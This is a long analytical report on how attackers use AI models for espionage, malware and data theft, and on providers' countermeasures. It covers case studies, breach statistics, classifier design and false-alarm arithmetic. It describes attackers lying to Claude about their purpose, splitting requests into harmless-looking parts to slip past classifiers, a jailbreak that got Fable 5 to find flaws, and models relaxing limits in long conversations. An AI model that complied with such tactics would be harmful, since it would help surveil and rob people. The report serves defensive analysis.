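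Consulting a model could help a program adapt to an unfamiliar machine, but it has drawbacks for a spy. The program depends on an outside service, whose provider can close the account, and it has to contact that service from inside the victim's network, where a defender might notice. If the model gives a wrong answer, the program may act on it before anyone can correct it. Attackers can avoid some of these problems by running the agents on their own server, as in Kaspersky's case, and most of the later operations seem to have worked that way.

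The February edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described more modest progress in late 2025, when attackers became more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malicious software. A summary on the DEV Community site, also titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, mentions another family of programs that used Gemini while running, but says that state groups had shown no breakthrough capabilities.

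By May, Google was describing a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale application", a phrase that describes how widely attackers used AI more than how well it worked. Larsen's summary of Google's May report, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, describes a notable first, in which Google found a criminal using an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and believed that AI had helped to develop the exploit. Mark0's summary of the same report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, describes a malicious program that uses a model to interpret the state of the device and work out what to do next.

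In September, Google reported on attackers' use of AI agents. In the clearest success, a criminal took less than six hours to build and launch a large password-stealing operation, according to CyberInsider. A Chinese state group was still experimenting with AI development tools to automate break-ins and the work that follows them, according to SecurityWeek.

The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says in its title that agents' activity "Crosses a Significant Threshold". Mancini (2026), writing for The Hill, explains that Google calls this threshold Stage 5, at which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google's accompanying statement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), sounds as though people were no longer involved. If Anthropic described GTG-1002 correctly, that group had reached Stage 5 more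 than a year earlier, so Google's announcement is better evidence that such attacks have become established than that they have just begun.

*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes a system that Google found on an exposed server. The system examined software updates to find the flaws they fixed, then built attacks on computers that had not yet installed them. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google did not say how many organisations the system had broken into. Some AI-written exploits failed, and the autonomous tools often left traces that security teams could recognise. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said that attackers were still mostly using known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

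Chinese and North Korean hackers used AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks, according to DiMolfetta's *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (2026). The article also reports that attackers used Cairn, a framework for AI agents, against organisations including some in American aerospace. A few days earlier, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reported break-ins with the same framework. The choice of targets suggests espionage, but Cairn is open source, so finding it on a network does not identify the attacker.

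### SilkParasite and the signs of AI authorship

Anthropic can read what people ask Claude to do, and CrowdStrike found transcripts, but an investigator usually has only the finished program and has to infer whether AI helped write it. Greig (2026) reports in *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware* that the security company Bitdefender did this in August 2026 for an operation it calls SilkParasite.

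The investigation started with a suspicious infection at a Central Asian government institution that dealt with the economy. It uncovered seven malware families, five of them previously unknown, and an operation that had run for almost a year. Bitdefender counted 65 infections with the most common program, mostly in Asia. It linked the operation to China because at least one program had a connection to another Chinese group and several addresses belonged to Chinese telecoms companies. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, although groups share tools and anyone can rent a server in another country.

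Bitdefender judged that AI had generated two of the deceptive emails. In the programs, the main sign of AI was a few leftover placeholders, which are bits of text such as "your company name here" that are meant to be replaced. Language models often produce placeholders, and a programmer in a hurry may overlook one.

But people also leave placeholders behind when they copy from templates, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much more common placeholders are in programs written with AI. Suppose that 30% of programs written with AI contain a leftover placeholder, compared with 3% of other programs. An investigator who thought AI involvement was 50% likely before finding a placeholder should think it 91% likely afterward. One who started at 10% should reach only 53%. Nobody has published such rates for espionage tools, and several placeholders left by the same careless programmer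 are not independent evidence.

The method also misses many cases because careful developers delete placeholders. A lack of placeholders is therefore weak evidence that a developer did not use AI. Even a certain identification would not show how much AI contributed, since the same placeholder could remain whether a model wrote the whole program or only ten lines.

Bitdefender thought AI's contribution was small. It described the developers as "capable humans" who did the engineering themselves and used AI to work faster. The developers deliberately made their code unlike earlier malware. The most common program's communications looked like ordinary cloud storage traffic, making them difficult to catch through behavioural detection. Bitdefender expects skilled groups to avoid using AI for work where mediocre code would expose them.

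Bitdefender went further and said that malware of this quality is still firmly the work of human professionals. GTG-20006 makes that harder to accept as a general rule, because its AI agents repeatedly rebuilt working espionage tools. But altering a tool until a security product stops recognising it is easier than designing a good one, so both companies may be right about what they saw. They also had different evidence, since Bitdefender could not watch the programmers at work, and Anthropic cannot see what a group does with other companies' models or with models run on its own computers, as the North Korean group Kimsuky has done.

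### Capable services and newcomers

The GTG-20006 case shows that a few operators could do work that had needed a larger team. Anthropic takes its recent cases, including this one, as evidence that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". This case doesn't support that claim, because if GTG-20006 is Midnight Blizzard, it was sophisticated before it used Claude. The same objection applies to SilkParasite and, if the attribution is right, to GTG-1002.

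For these groups, AI mainly increased the number of attempts per actor in SaferAI's formula. Vapor Panda had spied since at least 2021, and CrowdStrike first saw it use AI in October 2026, when its list of targets grew. Any change in Vapor Panda's chance of success is much harder to see, because nobody has published a comparable success rate for the group without AI. These cases do not support the negative uplift that SaferAI's simulated experts estimated for a top state unit.

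State groups also had things that a model does not supply. They had targets that somebody wanted information about, files from earlier break-ins, and people who could tell a real password from an invented one. GTG-1002 probably also had other teams to take over the access it gained. A newcomer who downloaded ARTEX would start with none of this, although much of it may be unnecessary for an easy target.

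Newcomers can get the scaffolding. GTG-1002 had to build its own in 2025, but less than a year later, Anthropic observed that freely available frameworks reproduced much of it. Scaffolding may spread even more easily than the exploits the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. Software makers could fix the flaws those exploits relied on, but updating a victim's computer will not stop a framework from working with newer AI models.

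The largest change may come in states between these two groups. A government with analysts, linguists and a list of dissidents, but few programmers, used to have to hire contractors, as the United Arab Emirates did, or buy from a commercial spyware firm. AI agents could replace some of these services. The publicly documented cases so far mostly concern Russia, China and North Korea, which already had capable hackers, so there is little evidence on whether this is happening.

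## Students, lone operators, criminals and surveillance vendors

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes one exception, a consultant probably based in Bamako who used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and calls, recognises a speaker who changes SIM cards, and writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the consultant designed the platform to get around that requirement.

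How much Claude contributed depends on what the consultant could have done alone. Claude would have saved a competent engineer the labour of a team, or supplied the missing skill to someone who couldn't have designed such a system. In SaferAI's formula, saving labour mostly lets existing spies attempt more, while supplying a skill lets new people start spying. Anthropic calls Claude the project's "primary engineering workforce" but doesn't assess the consultant's ability. It seems more likely that Claude saved labour, because a person who could specify a system like this probably knew a good deal about phone networks.

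The platform takes its data from the phone networks, so nobody had to break into a phone. This works only where a government has power over the phone companies, and it would not have helped Mali read a foreign ministry's mail. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the government now runs the platform locally with other models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target.

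### A vendor and a recruiter

S2T, which public sources describe as an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, had a product long before it used Claude. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported on an S2T brochure found among leaked Colombian military files. The brochure offered fake accounts that could enter private chat groups, collect the members' names and eventually help break into their devices.

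In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it attributes to S2T or to someone working for it. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. The posts came from people in Iran and the Gulf, and the resulting briefings were in formal Arabic, in the style of a government report. The user had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no sign that it had progressed to targeting anyone's devices. Analysts could have sorted the posts by hand, but much more slowly, so AI seems to have saved labour here too. That may still matter a great deal to the people under surveillance, because a vendor that can sort posts with so little labour doesn't need to start from a list of suspects.

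Another operator in the same report clearly lacked a skill unrelated to programming. This person, who Anthropic thinks with low confidence was a contractor for Chinese state security, spoke no Arabic but tried to recruit informants in Syria who could report on armed Uyghur units. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and played an expert who checked whether the deception would convince a native speaker. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone accepted the operator's offer of payment, but Claude did the work of a linguist, whom a small crew of spies would previously have struggled to do without.

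### Malware developers

A ransomware seller in Britain comes closer to the usual fear about code-writing models, that they let people with little skill build malware. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says the seller developed several versions with Claude and was advertising them on criminal forums by January 2025. The ransomware alone cost $400, a kit with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding other programs from antivirus software $1,200. In a shorter summary, Anthropic (2025) says the seller had "only basic coding skills".

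Anthropic concluded that the seller couldn't write the difficult parts, such as the encryption, or fix them without help. A request for code doesn't prove that the person couldn't have written it, since good programmers routinely make such requests. But if Anthropic is right, AI replaced a skill that used to take years to learn.

The effect on other criminals is less clear. Anthropic judged the ransomware capable and says the seller found customers, but gives no number of buyers or victims. The prices also resemble those of the exploit kits that criminals could buy before code-writing models existed, so for buyers the new seller was one more supplier.

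A Russian-speaking developer in the same report had strong knowledge of how Windows works and relied on Claude to turn that knowledge into malicious programs. The developer knew what to ask for, so AI mostly saved time. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service that checks files for malicious code, within two hours of Claude writing them. Victims may have uploaded them, or the developer may have, perhaps to see which security products recognised them.

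In a more direct example from the September 2026 report, an Iranian user with free accounts built a Windows espionage tool that recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and copied saved passwords. A related Android app uploaded the phone's contacts, messages and media. Anthropic saw the user build and test this software but did not see it used on victims. The report does not assess the user's skill, so the case shows that a model can help produce a complete espionage tool, but not whether this user needed the help.

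### GTG-10007

Two undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering took part in a larger operation that Anthropic calls GTG-10007. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the operation's search for flaws to "two Chinese undergraduates", which makes it sound more like a student project than Anthropic's account does. Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates and doesn't describe the others' training.

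The group targeted about fifty organisations, including several governments and companies in education, energy, health care and finance, but far fewer break-ins are confirmed. It took student data in bulk from an education-technology company, and names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also got into a retailer's live systems. Its members worked hands-on only against victims in China, so the activity against foreign targets was probably mostly automated reconnaissance and attempted break-ins.

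The group's search for software flaws was more unusual. AI agents analysed security products and network devices around the clock, wrote exploits for suspected flaws and tested them on the group's own copies. One project produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may have been false alarms, like most of the flaws Claude Mythos Preview reported to the maintainers of curl. But the group confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product and built working exploits for several families of network devices.

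Students with one internship would not normally produce results like these, so AI probably supplied some skill as well as a lot of labour. But the students were not really novices in RAND's sense. They resemble the people in the competition studies who had related technical training and seemed to benefit most from AI, and they worked with others who may have known more.

Another thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, including pages from US military and government websites. A related program summarised and scored this material in the style of an intelligence report. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says this collection matched state priorities, but it does not attribute the group to a government. The students may have been working for one, hoping to impress one, or building something to sell.

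### A hacktivist and a criminal collective

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 spent a month using stolen access to Claude to attack European political parties, news media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included details of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records, some of which gave people's political opinions. The hacktivist also tried to take over the accounts of editorial staff at one news outlet.

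The hacktivist then combined this material with earlier leaks in a dark-web search engine holding tens of millions of entries, where visitors could look up people linked to a political movement by name. One attack exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. The hacktivist and Claude developed and debugged the exploit in one session, and it worked on at least four sites.

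Anthropic presents the case as AI turning a low-level hacktivist into the equivalent of an advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a well-organised group that stays in a network for a long time. But it doesn't report what this person could do before. Someone who builds a scanner for exposed access keys and directs a team of agents has probably programmed before. The amount of work is harder to explain without AI. One person attacked 42 organisations and built a large search engine in about the time a small software company might take to build just the search engine.

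The hacktivist's success rate was one in three, while GTG-1002 broke into only a handful of about 30 targets. But party websites and campaign software are probably easier targets than technology companies and government agencies, so the difference doesn't show that the hacktivist was better at breaking in.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, worked on a larger scale. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same campaign collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attackers used one stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

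Anthropic thinks these criminals often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal and left it to work out where the valuable data was. If so, AI supplied knowledge that an intruder used to need on every new network. But it didn't prevent careless mistakes. One operator left a server address and several access tokens exposed, much as the spies who targeted Tibetan activists had left their server open to researchers.

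A similar criminal in Anthropic's August 2025 report contributed more to the attacks. This extortionist used Claude Code to attack at least 17 organisations in a month, but first gave the agent a file of preferred methods and instructions. Anthropic called the person sophisticated.

### An ordinary intrusion

Most intrusions are less remarkable than the ones Anthropic chooses to publish. In *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, the security company Huntress describes one it investigated in June 2026. The intruder logged in with stolen credentials, ran a script that listed the network's users and computers, and about half an hour later brought in an ordinary file-transfer program, apparently to copy data out.

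An AI model almost certainly wrote the script. It tried five ways of finding the same server and produced a neatly formatted report that a thief had no obvious use for. It still contained an example server name that the intruder should have replaced. The script's title included the words "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that earlier attempts had failed. Together, these signs are much stronger evidence of AI than the few placeholders Bitdefender found in SilkParasite's programs.

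Huntress says AI "isn't changing the game by any means" in this incident. Free programs for listing a network's contents had long existed, and the intruder used a well-known one later in the same attack. The forgotten server name suggests the intruder didn't fully understand the script, so AI may have replaced skill here, but a free program would have done the same. The script's one clear advantage was that no security product had a signature for it. But it was noisy, and Huntress reconstructed all of it from the victim's logs.

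### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts covers many people too minor for their own case study. Of the account holders, 560 asked Claude for help developing malware, compared with 54 who used it to move through a network. The typical account holder sought help with 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues remark that five years ago such a range might have suggested a well-resourced operation.

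To compare the accounts, Guru and colleagues gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts, which cover the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. SaferAI's formula multiplies its factors instead. The table shows the difference with three invented people and, for simplicity, a scale from 0 to 10 for each part.

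| Invented person | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious beginner who produces a working worm by accident | 0 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| Developer of new malware with no known victim | 8 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Active criminal who gets minor help from a model | 6 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 72 |

Multiplication would hide the first two people, whom a company would want to see when deciding which accounts to investigate. Addition reveals them but ranks the active criminal last, even though only the criminal has hurt anyone. The score is therefore useful for flagging accounts to investigate, but it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed or how much damage it would do, and a doubled score would not mean twice the harm.

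The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most of that increase must be in the medium category, because more than half of the later accounts were rated medium, which leaves at most about 6% for high and critical combined.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Claude also improved during the year, and because the score includes the model's contribution, the same person with the same plans could have scored higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. That person would be more dangerous, but the higher score wouldn't show that more dangerous people had started using Claude. The researchers also saw more people of low and moderate skill use the model in live operations, which is consistent with AI supplying knowledge as well as labour.

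#### Skill and the risk score

The attackers' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the other parts. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before calculating this, because otherwise they would partly have been comparing skill with itself. Removing it barely changed the ranking of the accounts.

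The way accounts enter a sample can weaken a correlation or even reverse it, so the correlation of 0.28 doesn't show that AI has made skill nearly irrelevant. Suppose that half of all skilled attackers and a tenth of unskilled ones use a model dangerously, and that a company examines only people who are either skilled or dangerous. Every unskilled person in its sample would then be dangerous, compared with half of the skilled ones, and skill would appear to make people safer. Anthropic's selection was surely less extreme, but it chose accounts whose activities it knew in enough detail to classify, so the correlation among all attackers may be stronger. Mistakes in judging people's skill would also weaken the correlation, and such mistakes are likely when a model has written much of the code.

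Selection also makes the study unsuitable for estimating how common these behaviours are, partly because a person who asks for malware is easier to notice than one who asks for a translation of a stolen email. The study omits people who used another company's model or ran one on their own computer. It also omits attackers who didn't use AI, so it can't show what proportion of attackers use it.

### Counts of breaches and attacks

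Broader evidence exists, but less of it concerns AI than the headlines suggest. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, with data from October 2024 to November 2025. Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate intrusions, supplied the data.

Its findings on attackers' use of AI have a much narrower basis. TechTarget reports that Verizon produced them with Anthropic, and according to the blog jcmunera, they concern 793 attackers who used Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Guru and colleagues say they gave Verizon eleven months of data and then added a twelfth for their own study. The two publications therefore describe nearly the same people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

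Verizon also compared the techniques that attackers asked Claude to help build into malware and other tools with those in older malware. A median of 55 known malware examples already used the same technique, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Most of these people were thus recreating something that already existed, as Huntress's intruder did. This lowers the likely uplift, though not to zero, because the existing programs may have been expensive, private or easy for security products to recognise.

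Verizon described AI's main effect as "currently operational" (quoted in CGTN, 2026), meaning that attackers were automating and scaling up methods that defenders already knew how to detect. Verizon added that this assessment might be obsolete, according to News Times' *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026). The data predate both Claude Mythos Preview and GTG-10007's search for zero-days.

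Some of the coverage went further than the evidence. CGTN's article opens by saying that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials in breaches. Verizon found that exploited flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the way in, by 31% to 13%, but it did not find that AI had detected those flaws. Slower patching, which would have helped attackers with or without AI, may also explain the change. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those under attack, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43.

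Criminals after money also dominate Verizon's data. Espionage was a motive in 21% of breaches in education and 15% in manufacturing, but in only 2% in health care and 3% in finance. The totals could therefore change while spying stays almost the same, or barely change when spies adopt new methods.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* found 56% more AI-driven attacks than a year earlier. The most common kinds were deepfakes, which imitate a real person's voice or appearance, and AI-enabled malware. More than one in four organisations studied had experienced an AI-driven attack, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. Together, these figures imply a share of about one in six the year before. All 602 organisations in IBM's study had suffered a breach, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*,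 so the share among organisations in general is probably lower. Victims also can't always tell whether a model wrote the malware used against them.

CrowdStrike reported a still higher figure, 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025, according to News Times. If this counts every attack by any group known to use AI, the number can rise without any additional attacks. Suppose ten groups each carry out 100 attacks a year, and two use AI in the first year and four in the second. Attacks by AI-enabled groups double from 200 to 400, while the total stays at 1,000. Such an increase is good evidence that more attackers are using AI, but weak evidence of uplift.

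### Whether sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers

Anthropic cites the hacktivist, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian group GTG-20006 as evidence that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The Russian group was probably sophisticated already, so the claim depends on the other two and on similar cases.

These cases are more persuasive alongside the tests. Given RAND's re-test, one would expect criminals to start attacking systems they don't understand, and Anthropic's investigators describe this happening. The ransomware seller apparently couldn't write encryption, and some ShinyHunters affiliates left an AI to navigate their victims' networks on its own. None of them had a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra, so an unskilled person with access to such a model, and a way past its safeguards, could presumably do more.

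Much of the opposing case comes from Anthropic's own caveats. The company chose these incidents because they were notable, not typical. Most of the methods were familiar, such as stolen passwords, deceptive emails and devices missing security updates, and a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. People also still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Most of the operators whose backgrounds are at all visible had some relevant ability. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies the affiliate was also extorting.

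Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reported a similar warning from Google that September. "Lesser-resourced" is a more careful term than "unsophisticated", because AI most visibly replaced staff and time for the hacktivist, the Malian consultant and the students. The ransomware seller remains the best example of someone who lacked the skill itself.

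The statement also seems more accurate for large, fast attacks than for quiet ones. The hacktivist published the stolen data, and extortionists have to tell their victims about the theft to get paid, so neither needed to stay hidden for long, whereas a spy usually does. None of the less skilled people in these cases appears to have kept covert access to a well-defended network for months, but the professionals behind SilkParasite kept their operation going for almost a year before Bitdefender exposed it.

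## Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring

A company that runs a model has several chances to stop someone who wants help with an espionage tool. It can train the model to refuse, check requests and answers with a separate system, pass suspicious requests to a weaker model, and review what an account has done over several weeks. None of this protects open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can run it themselves and remove its safeguards.

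Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which sells its strongest model in two versions: Claude Fable, which is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos, which has fewer restrictions and is for customers Anthropic has vetted.

### Training to refuse

Developers train a model on examples of harmful requests to decline and sensitive but legitimate ones to answer. The model can consider the whole conversation, but it usually can't check whether any of it is true. GTG-1002's operators, for example, misled Claude about the purpose of their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. In long conversations, it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

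Refusals also depend on the product. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.7% of harmful requests. On Anthropic's website, which adds such instructions, the figure was 99.5%, or about a tenth as many failures. The requests covered 16 subjects, including illegal drugs, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the model handles hacking requests.

In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those, or about one in five of all participants with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues report that refusals made participants less efficient, but the trial can't show by how much because it had no group with unrestricted models. The participants were also taking part in an authorised exercise, which the models had no way to detect.

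Che and colleagues gave ten models from four families the steps of eight attack tasks one at a time, and the models rarely refused. In separate testing, the same models did recognise the safety concerns.

The two findings are compatible because RAND counted people who were refused at least once, while Che and colleagues looked at individual steps. If a participant sends 70 requests in a day and the model has a 1% chance of refusing each one, the participant has about a 50% chance of being refused at least once.

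A refusal that only delays someone can still reduce uplift. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) measures safeguards by the effort an attacker needs to get around them. It compares the risk with no AI assistant, with an unprotected one and with a protected one. Suppose attackers willing to spend 40 hours succeed 5% of the time without AI, 30% with an unprotected model, and 12% with a protected model that wastes much of their time. The safeguards would then remove 18 of the 25 percentage points of uplift, even if every attacker eventually got some answers.

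The benefit of refusals depends on the attacker's patience. RAND thought that AI helped novices partly by motivating them to carry on, and repeated refusals may take that motivation away. An intelligence service is less likely to give up.

### Dual use and harmless-looking parts

Espionage tools share most of their functions with ordinary software, so a model that refused to write those functions would be of little use to programmers. The harm may come only from how someone combines the functions. Programmers also routinely divide their work into small requests, so doing this isn't suspicious.

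Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and described in July 2026 how Fable 5 should handle each.

| Category | Examples | Intended handling |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Spyware, hiding from security software, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
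| Low-risk dual use | Researching publicly visible systems or people, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow |

Anthropic concedes that defenders also use some of the prohibited techniques. It prohibits those techniques because they help attackers much more than they help defenders. In the high-risk category, whether work is legitimate or an attack depends on who is doing it and with whose permission.

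Building spyware is clearly prohibited, but other parts of espionage are harder to categorize. Research on people is low-risk dual use, and deception without malware falls outside the cybersecurity classifiers, although other classifiers cover some of what these exclude. Stealing passwords is in the high-risk category, so a classifier might well catch fake login pages like those used by the group that spied on Tibetan activists, but a convincing fake conference invitation can't be told from a real one by its text.

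Anthropic has since changed one of the limits. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Having the source code is only a rough sign that someone is a defender, because anyone can read open-source code and a company may have good reason to examine a compiled program it has bought.

Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes rating each request on five parameters, including how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow if the person meant to attack, and how much expertise the answer contains. This makes the trade-off between hindering attackers and helping defenders explicit. But requests for the small parts of a large program would presumably each get a low rating, so someone still has to consider them together.

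### Classifiers and signals from inside the model

A classifier is a system, separate from the main model, that labels requests, answers or model activity as permitted or harmful. Because it is separate, a false story that gets the main model to comply may not get past the classifier.

Fable's cybersecurity check has two stages. As a model processes text, it calculates large sets of numbers, called activations, that partly reflect what the text is about. Anthropic runs a small program, called a probe, on all traffic to look for particular patterns in these activations. Anything that seems related to cybersecurity goes to a second language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

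The probe can detect a subject that the user never names, but not whether the user has permission. The second model can't catch a malicious conversation that the probe misses, because it examines only what the probe passes on. If the probe passes on 98% of malicious conversations and the second model catches 97% of those, the two together catch about 95%.

Anthropic trained the second model on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers, with an emphasis on long agent tasks, whose purpose may become clear only gradually. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a test of exploit writing in which the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. An agent can do a fair amount of work in 27 turns, but the early turns apparently achieved little, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that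 the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on the hacking tasks in its tests.

Those tests had an openly offensive goal, which a real spy would try to disguise. The company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in ten sessions it obtained useful material through requests that Anthropic's policy allows because each was defensive or educational by itself. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit, and in the other four the decisive steps came from outside Fable 5.1. Such requests look harmless separately, and a classifier that blocked them all would also block a lot of ordinary programming.

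A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale is based on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it requires, and how easily others could find it. Like uplift, the score depends on what existing tools can already do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

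An incident in June 2026 prompted the work on this scale. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one instance to write code demonstrating a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure because weaker models could do the same. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine programming.

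Anthropic was judging its own product, but others have tested it too. In over 1,000 hours of testing before Fable 5's release, an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak would let someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can notice the attempts.

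### Diversion to a weaker model

When the classifiers flag a cybersecurity request to Fable, the user usually gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, still works this way. A slightly worse answer harms an innocent user less than no answer would, so Anthropic can flag more requests.

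Anthropic concludes that Fable provides no uplift on cybersecurity tasks relative to Opus 4.8. That is a reasonable comparison for deciding whether to release Fable, since Opus 4.8 was already available, but an attacker whose request is diverted to Opus 4.8 may still get help. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 earned 40% of the available points in the exploit-writing test, compared with 78% for Mythos 5 and 34% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, so a diverted request may fail.

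None of the hacking and espionage cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos. This is fairly weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted up to August, and Fable had been continuously available only since 1 July. The report also leaves out any attackers whom Anthropic missed. The attackers in these cases did a lot of damage with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, the same families that now answer Fable's diverted requests.

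### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider handles one million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 95 malicious sessions and 9,999 innocent ones, so only 0.94% of the 10,094 flagged sessions are malicious.

The classifier is quite accurate, but it still raises 9,999 false alarms because innocent sessions outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the provider responds to them. Sending those sessions to a weaker model would annoy users, and banning the customers would be clearly unreasonable. Reviewing each flag for ten minutes would take nearly 1,700 hours.

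Flags are more informative when the provider counts them across an account's sessions. Suppose the sessions come from 100,000 accounts with ten sessions each, ten of these accounts are responsible for all the malicious sessions, and the provider reviews an account only after three flags. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, all ten malicious accounts will almost certainly reach three flags, but only about 11 innocent accounts will, so nearly half of the accounts under review are malicious. But a malicious account can have several sessions before anyone reviews it, so the provider still needs to block or divert individual requests.

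In practice, the mistakes won't be independent, because a penetration tester does similar work every day and the classifier will probably misjudge it the same way each time. Suppose 1,000 accounts belong to honest testers and the classifier flags 20% of their sessions, while its overall error rate stays at 1%. About 320 of the testers then reach three flags, and the share of accounts under review that are malicious falls to about 3%.

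Human reviewers can check information that the classifier lacks, such as whether the customer is an established security company or whether the target's owner ordered the test. If they clear 95% of the innocent accounts but also one malicious account, the provider bans nine attackers and about 16 honest customers.

| Rule in the invented example | Malicious, caught | Innocent, caught | Share that is malicious |
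|---|---|---|---|
| Flag each suspicious session | 95 of 100 sessions | 9,999 sessions | 0.9% |
| Review accounts after three flags, independent mistakes | 10 of 10 accounts | About 11 accounts | 47% |
| Review accounts after three flags, 1,000 honest testers | 10 of 10 accounts | About 328 accounts | 3% |
| Ban after human review, 1,000 honest testers | 9 of 10 accounts | About 16 accounts | 35% |

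Sixteen wrongful bans are still a lot for removing nine attackers, so a provider might require stronger evidence before reviewers ban an account, and accept that more attackers will keep their accounts. It could also verify defenders in advance, which would keep many of them out of the review.

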